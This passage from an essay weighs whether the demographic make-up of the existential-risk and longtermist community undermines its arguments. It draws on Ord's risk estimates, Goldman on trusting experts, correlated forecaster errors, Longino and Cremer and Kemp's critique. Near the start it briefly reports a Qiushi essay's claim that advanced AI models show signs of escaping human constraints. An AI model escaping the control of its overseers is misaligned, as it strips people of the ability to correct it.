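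Warnings about existential risk from AI have also come from people who are neither white Western philosophers nor dependent on Good Ventures for funding. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

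The essay's weight as evidence depends on where its argument came from, and it is probably not an independent discovery of the danger. A British mathematician coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, Bostrom and others made it central to the case for AI safety, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has long been available in Chinese. The essay would be better evidence of independent discovery if it rested on Chinese researchers' own tests of AI systems. The Party also has its own reasons to want firm control over a powerful technology and a say in any international rules about it.

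Even a borrowed argument is informative about the priority claim. If the case for AI risk appealed only to people with the background of Oxford longtermists, it should have failed to persuade officials in Beijing, who could easily have dismissed it as a Western obsession. Its publication in a journal like Qiushi suggests that it can persuade people from other backgrounds, but doesn't show what a farmer in Henan would put first. Qiushi's writers are an elite too, and quite possibly a mostly male one, so the comparison is a much better test of the influence of race and nationality than of gender or power.

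## Whether a group's make-up counts against its arguments

Even if Torres is right that the community ranks AI above climate change because so many of its members are white men, that would explain the ranking without showing whether it is correct. To reject a claim merely because of its origin is to commit the genetic fallacy. An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither depends on who makes the argument. For example, Greaves and MacAskill multiply tiny probabilities by enormous populations, and the result is the same whoever does the calculation.

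Some of longtermism's sternest critics accept that arguments should be judged apart from who makes them. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, is probably the best-known critique from inside the field. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at its Cambridge counterpart. Cremer introduced the paper in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, and asked readers to assume that "it doesn't matter who said it". An essay in Radical Philosophy, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, finds a racist strain in longtermist thinking. Its author is troubled that a group of white men at an elite university invented the view, but adds that the objections are "not at base" about that. They are mostly about the method of adding up wellbeing from no particular point of view, which the author thinks hides the history that left some people poor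 and exposed. A reader can assess that objection without knowing who the longtermists are.

The community's make-up can't refute its arguments, but it may matter for the many claims the community makes that outsiders can't check.

### Estimates taken on trust

The best-known example is Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years, 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Ord gives reasons for these figures but does not calculate them from those reasons. In the revised version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) note that the AI figure relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, and they doubt that the survey can settle whether AI is an existential risk. A reader can follow all of Ord's reasons and still not know whether they support 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, so anyone who repeats the figure is relying partly on his judgment.

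The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that an outsider in this position can use to decide whom to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past success. Goldman thinks past success may be the best of these, but it is almost no help here. Nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, and our survival so far fits an estimated risk of 1 in 10 about as well as one of 1 in 1,000.

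Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A researcher paid by donors who fear AI has an interest of this kind, and so does an engineer paid to build it. These financial interests are good reasons for caution, but they would apply equally to researchers of any race or gender.

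You also can't get a new estimate from distrust alone. If you decide that the community's judgement is worth little, you should move back towards what you would have believed without it, which could be higher or lower. Suppose you give half your trust to Ord and half to a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000. Your average is about 1 in 20, still fifty times Ord's figure for climate change. For the two risks to be equal, Ord's figures would have to be wrong by a combined factor of 100, for example with the AI figure ten times too high and the climate figure ten times too low. That would be a large error, but it is possible in guesses about something that has never happened.

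Ozy Brennan argues in Asterisk that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts like these. In Brennan's view, people who think AI may kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, people who don't think so worry about the climate, and philosophy has little to do with it. I think this goes too far, since Torres also rejects the definition of existential risk behind both of Ord's figures. But a lot still depends on how far we can trust those figures.

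### Premises nobody questions

A group's make-up could spoil its judgement if everyone in it takes the same thing for granted. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that scientists need background assumptions to connect evidence with theory, and that people who share an assumption often can't see it. One of her examples is the chipped stones left by early humans. Anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted them as hunting tools. Others, many of them women, pointed out that people could have used the stones to gather and prepare plants. Longino thinks a scientific community earns trust by giving critics places to speak, sharing standards with them, responding to what they say, and treating them roughly as intellectual equals.

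Standpoint theorists such as Sandra Harding hold that people at the bottom of a social order can be better placed to see how it works, because they have to deal with parts of it that others can ignore. Most add that this insight takes thought and effort and doesn't come automatically with being poor or a woman.

Brennan, who defends effective altruists against Torres, describes a similar blind spot in Silicon Valley. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely and Andreessen opposes any delay, yet both assume that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would seem more striking to a medieval peasant than their disagreements. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label is most useful when it draws attention to assumptions like these, and wants to hear more from people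 "who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16". This criticism is about people's reading habits, which may correlate with their gender and nationality but aren't the same thing.

The soundness claim needs an example of a premise that escaped notice in this way. Cremer and Kemp suggest the belief that nobody can stop a powerful technology from arriving, so people can at most influence the order in which technologies come. They object that governments have stopped some. For instance, a 1976 treaty against weather warfare seems to have curtailed research on weather modification. But Yudkowsky, a member of the community, has rejected the same belief, at least for AI.

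A better candidate is the assumption that a permanent return to life without farming would be an existential catastrophe. Ord counts it as one, and Cremer and Kemp ask why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should agree. Someone from a hunter-gatherer society would have had an obvious reason to ask this as soon as Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002. Cremer and Kemp asked it from Oxford and Cambridge, so the question didn't require an outsider, although an outsider might have asked it sooner. But this example doesn't support Torres on climate change. Warming seems likelier to cause a collapse than to kill everyone, so removing permanent collapse from the definition would probably lower Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change.

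Under Longino's standard, a community must also listen to criticism. In the forum post, Cremer reports that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, largely because they were afraid of offending funders. Under the post, MacAskill offered to find money for critical work, and a commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever gave the warning had not spoken for the organization. The fear may have been mistaken, but it could still keep people of any background quiet.

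### Shared error

When many people agree, that is usually a reason to believe them, but a weaker one if they would all have made the same mistake. Goldman shows this with Bayes's rule. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that she believes it doubles the odds that it is true. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, the odds double again. But if he is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement doesn't change the odds.

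A similar calculation works for numerical estimates. Take *J* forecasters whose errors are equally large on average, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two of them. Correlation makes the variance of their average 1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ* times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. The group therefore carries the information of only

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the result to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3. Adding another 900 forecasters of the same kind would still leave it at about 3.3.

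| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasters that 100 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.3 is a modest assumption. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied more than fifty years of forecasts by professional economists in the United States. Averaging many forecasts cut the expected squared error to about 60% of a single forecaster's for inflation, but only to about 80% for economic growth. Five to ten forecasters were enough for most of the gain. By the formula above, those limits correspond to correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.8. Some of that correlation comes from shocks that no economist could have foreseen, whatever their background, so a more varied panel wouldn't remove that part. Nobody can measure the equivalent correlation for forecasts of extinction, because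 there are no outcomes to compare them with.

Replacing half of the 100 forecasters with people from a different background might leave the correlation between errors at 0.3 within each half but lower it to 0.1 between the halves. The group would then be worth about 4.8 independent forecasters instead of 3.3. But if the newcomers' errors also had a correlation of 0.3 with everyone else's, the change would not help. The benefit of recruiting them depends on what makes people's errors alike.

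Broomell and Budescu model an expert's judgment as a weighted average of pieces of information, plus some random error. Experts agree more when they weight the information in the same way, and above all when the pieces of information are closely related. Broomell and Budescu mention similar education and training as causes of agreement, but they didn't test race or gender. Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that two experts who learned the same skills at the same institution from the same people will probably offer similar perspectives, however independently they make up their minds.

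This is a serious problem for the hope that demographic variety will correct the community's errors. A woman from Nairobi who learned about AI risk from the same books and five-week course as the men beside her may well make the same mistakes, while a rich white volcanologist who has read none of those books might make different ones. Background could still matter where people draw on experience, for instance in judging how a poor country would cope with a failed harvest, or how far to trust a government with emergency powers. But shared training and reading may well cause more of the correlation than race or gender does. A low correlation isn't always a good sign either, because careless experts also agree less in Broomell and Budescu's model.

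Cremer and Kemp rely on a more ambitious result, which Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in 2004. Under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers will beat a group of the individually best ones, because the best ones tend to search in the same way and get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that Hong and Page had nearly assumed their conclusion. Their conditions guarantee that wherever one solver gets stuck, another in the pool can do better, and allow the group of "best" solvers to consist of copies of a single one. The solvers are also search procedures, which have no race or gender. Using a variety of methods can certainly help, but the theorem is no guide to whom a group should recruit.

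Wright doubts that any purely formal proof could show that experts are more reliable when they are more independent of one another. Experts who influence one another are more likely to agree on falsehoods, but they may also be more likely to agree on truths. Wright argues instead that an error is less likely to get past a group with a wider range of critical viewpoints. That seems right and gives the soundness claim some support. But Wright's main example of a wider range varies the panel's expertise, replacing three central-bank economists with a central-bank economist, an experimental economist and a sociologist.

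### Unrepresentative values

Cremer and Kemp mainly object to the field's values. They argue that the study of existential risk is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism and strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the largest possible sum of wellbeing, including the wellbeing of people who would otherwise never exist. On Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find it strange that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

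Cremer and Kemp are probably right, though their evidence is indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Neither figure measures what most people think, and they admit that nobody knows how many people would accept some of the approach's premises.

A representative group could also hold unrepresentative views. For example, a community with humanity's exact mix of races, sexes and incomes could still consist entirely of total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp list income, class, ethnicity, gender and nationality among the ways the field is too uniform, but they single out profession, because analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels.

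They also concede, though Torres's readers often miss it, that representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right". They wrote that sentence in 2021 and kept it in 2024. They argue instead that relying on a single unusual view is risky when we don't know which moral view is correct.

Defenders answer that moral reformers have often been an unrepresentative minority. Benjamin Lay attacked slavery in the 1730s, when few people shared his opinion, and Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held unpopular views about animals and women. These examples show that the majority can be wrong, but they give less reason to trust any particular minority, since we remember the reformers and have forgotten a much larger number of cranks. Bentham and Mill were also arguing on behalf of people with less power than themselves, whereas longtermism seems to suit some of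 the billionaires who pay for it. A longtermist can reply that people who don't exist yet have the least power of anyone.

Moral uncertainty isn't obviously a reason to follow majority opinion either. One method is to weight what is at stake under each moral theory by how likely you think the theory is to be true. A 1% chance that 100 trillion possible future lives matter as much as ours then counts for as much as a trillion lives, far more than the 8 billion people now alive. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that such methods tend to favour total utilitarianism when large future populations are at stake. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the method, but it does show that moral uncertainty doesn't automatically support democracy.

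Another defence appeals to the division of labour. People who care unusually strongly about extinction can study it, while people with other values run most other institutions, and everyone gets more of what they want. On this view, it is no more worrying that longtermists are over-represented in existential-risk research than that animal lovers are over-represented in animal charities.

### Deciding for everyone

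The comparison with animal charities fails because this field claims to act for all of humanity. In one paper, Bostrom considers the possibility that some future invention will let almost anyone destroy civilisation. Preventing that might require constant surveillance of everybody, including people who reject the reasoning, perhaps by making them wear tags that carry cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom listed policy implications, so this was more than a thought experiment.

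A defender can say that no government would adopt a surveillance plan just because a small research field liked it. Laws have to get past voters, courts and rival interests, and an academic who persuades a minister is doing what academics in every field do. This seems a fair reply about surveillance, but it is less reassuring about AI companies, which can expose everyone to a new technology without asking a parliament. If longtermists helped to found such companies, as Torres says, that supports the legitimacy claim better than anything they have published.

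But leaving dangerous technologies unrestrained doesn't give everyone a say either. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that armed forces, huge technology firms and powerful states create most of the hazards. An unelected group's campaign to restrain a dangerous technology may still reduce the power that other unelected groups have over the public.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge the field's policy proposals. They expect these assemblies to stop extreme measures, since people are unlikely to vote to sacrifice a billion living people for a slightly better chance of colonising the galaxy. The longtermist's best reply is that future generations can't attend, so a vote among the living also leaves out most of the people the decision may affect. This is a real gap in the proposal, but it doesn't follow that a self-appointed group may represent future generations instead.

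Some people in the field have taken up part of the criticism. In *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which followed a workshop in May 2023, Futerman and colleagues (2023) called for more disciplines, such as anthropology and peace studies, and for more geographic, economic, gender and racial diversity. The 18 signatories included researchers from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. They admitted that the change would take time and money, cause more conflict, and require influential people to give up some power.

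One commenter objected that the signatories didn't want every kind of diversity, or they would be asking for more Trump supporters. The commenter thought they wanted diversity of identity plus left-wing environmentalism. The accusation of bad faith seems unfair, given how much the signatories disagree with each other, but the commenter had a point about their selectivity. In the American poll on likely causes of extinction, opinions on climate change differed far more by party than by race or gender. Recruiting conservatives would therefore probably widen the range of opinion on climate change more than recruiting women would, though not in the direction Torres would like.

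The legitimacy claim depends less on who belongs to the field than on who makes its decisions. A field with the same make-up as humanity would still have no mandate if a few donors chose its members and set its budget. Futerman and colleagues recognise the problem with donors, and want the whole community to share the power to support different approaches. That would transfer power from funders to researchers. People outside the field would gain a say only through something like Cremer and Kemp's assemblies, and only if governments and companies agreed to wait for the assemblies' answer.
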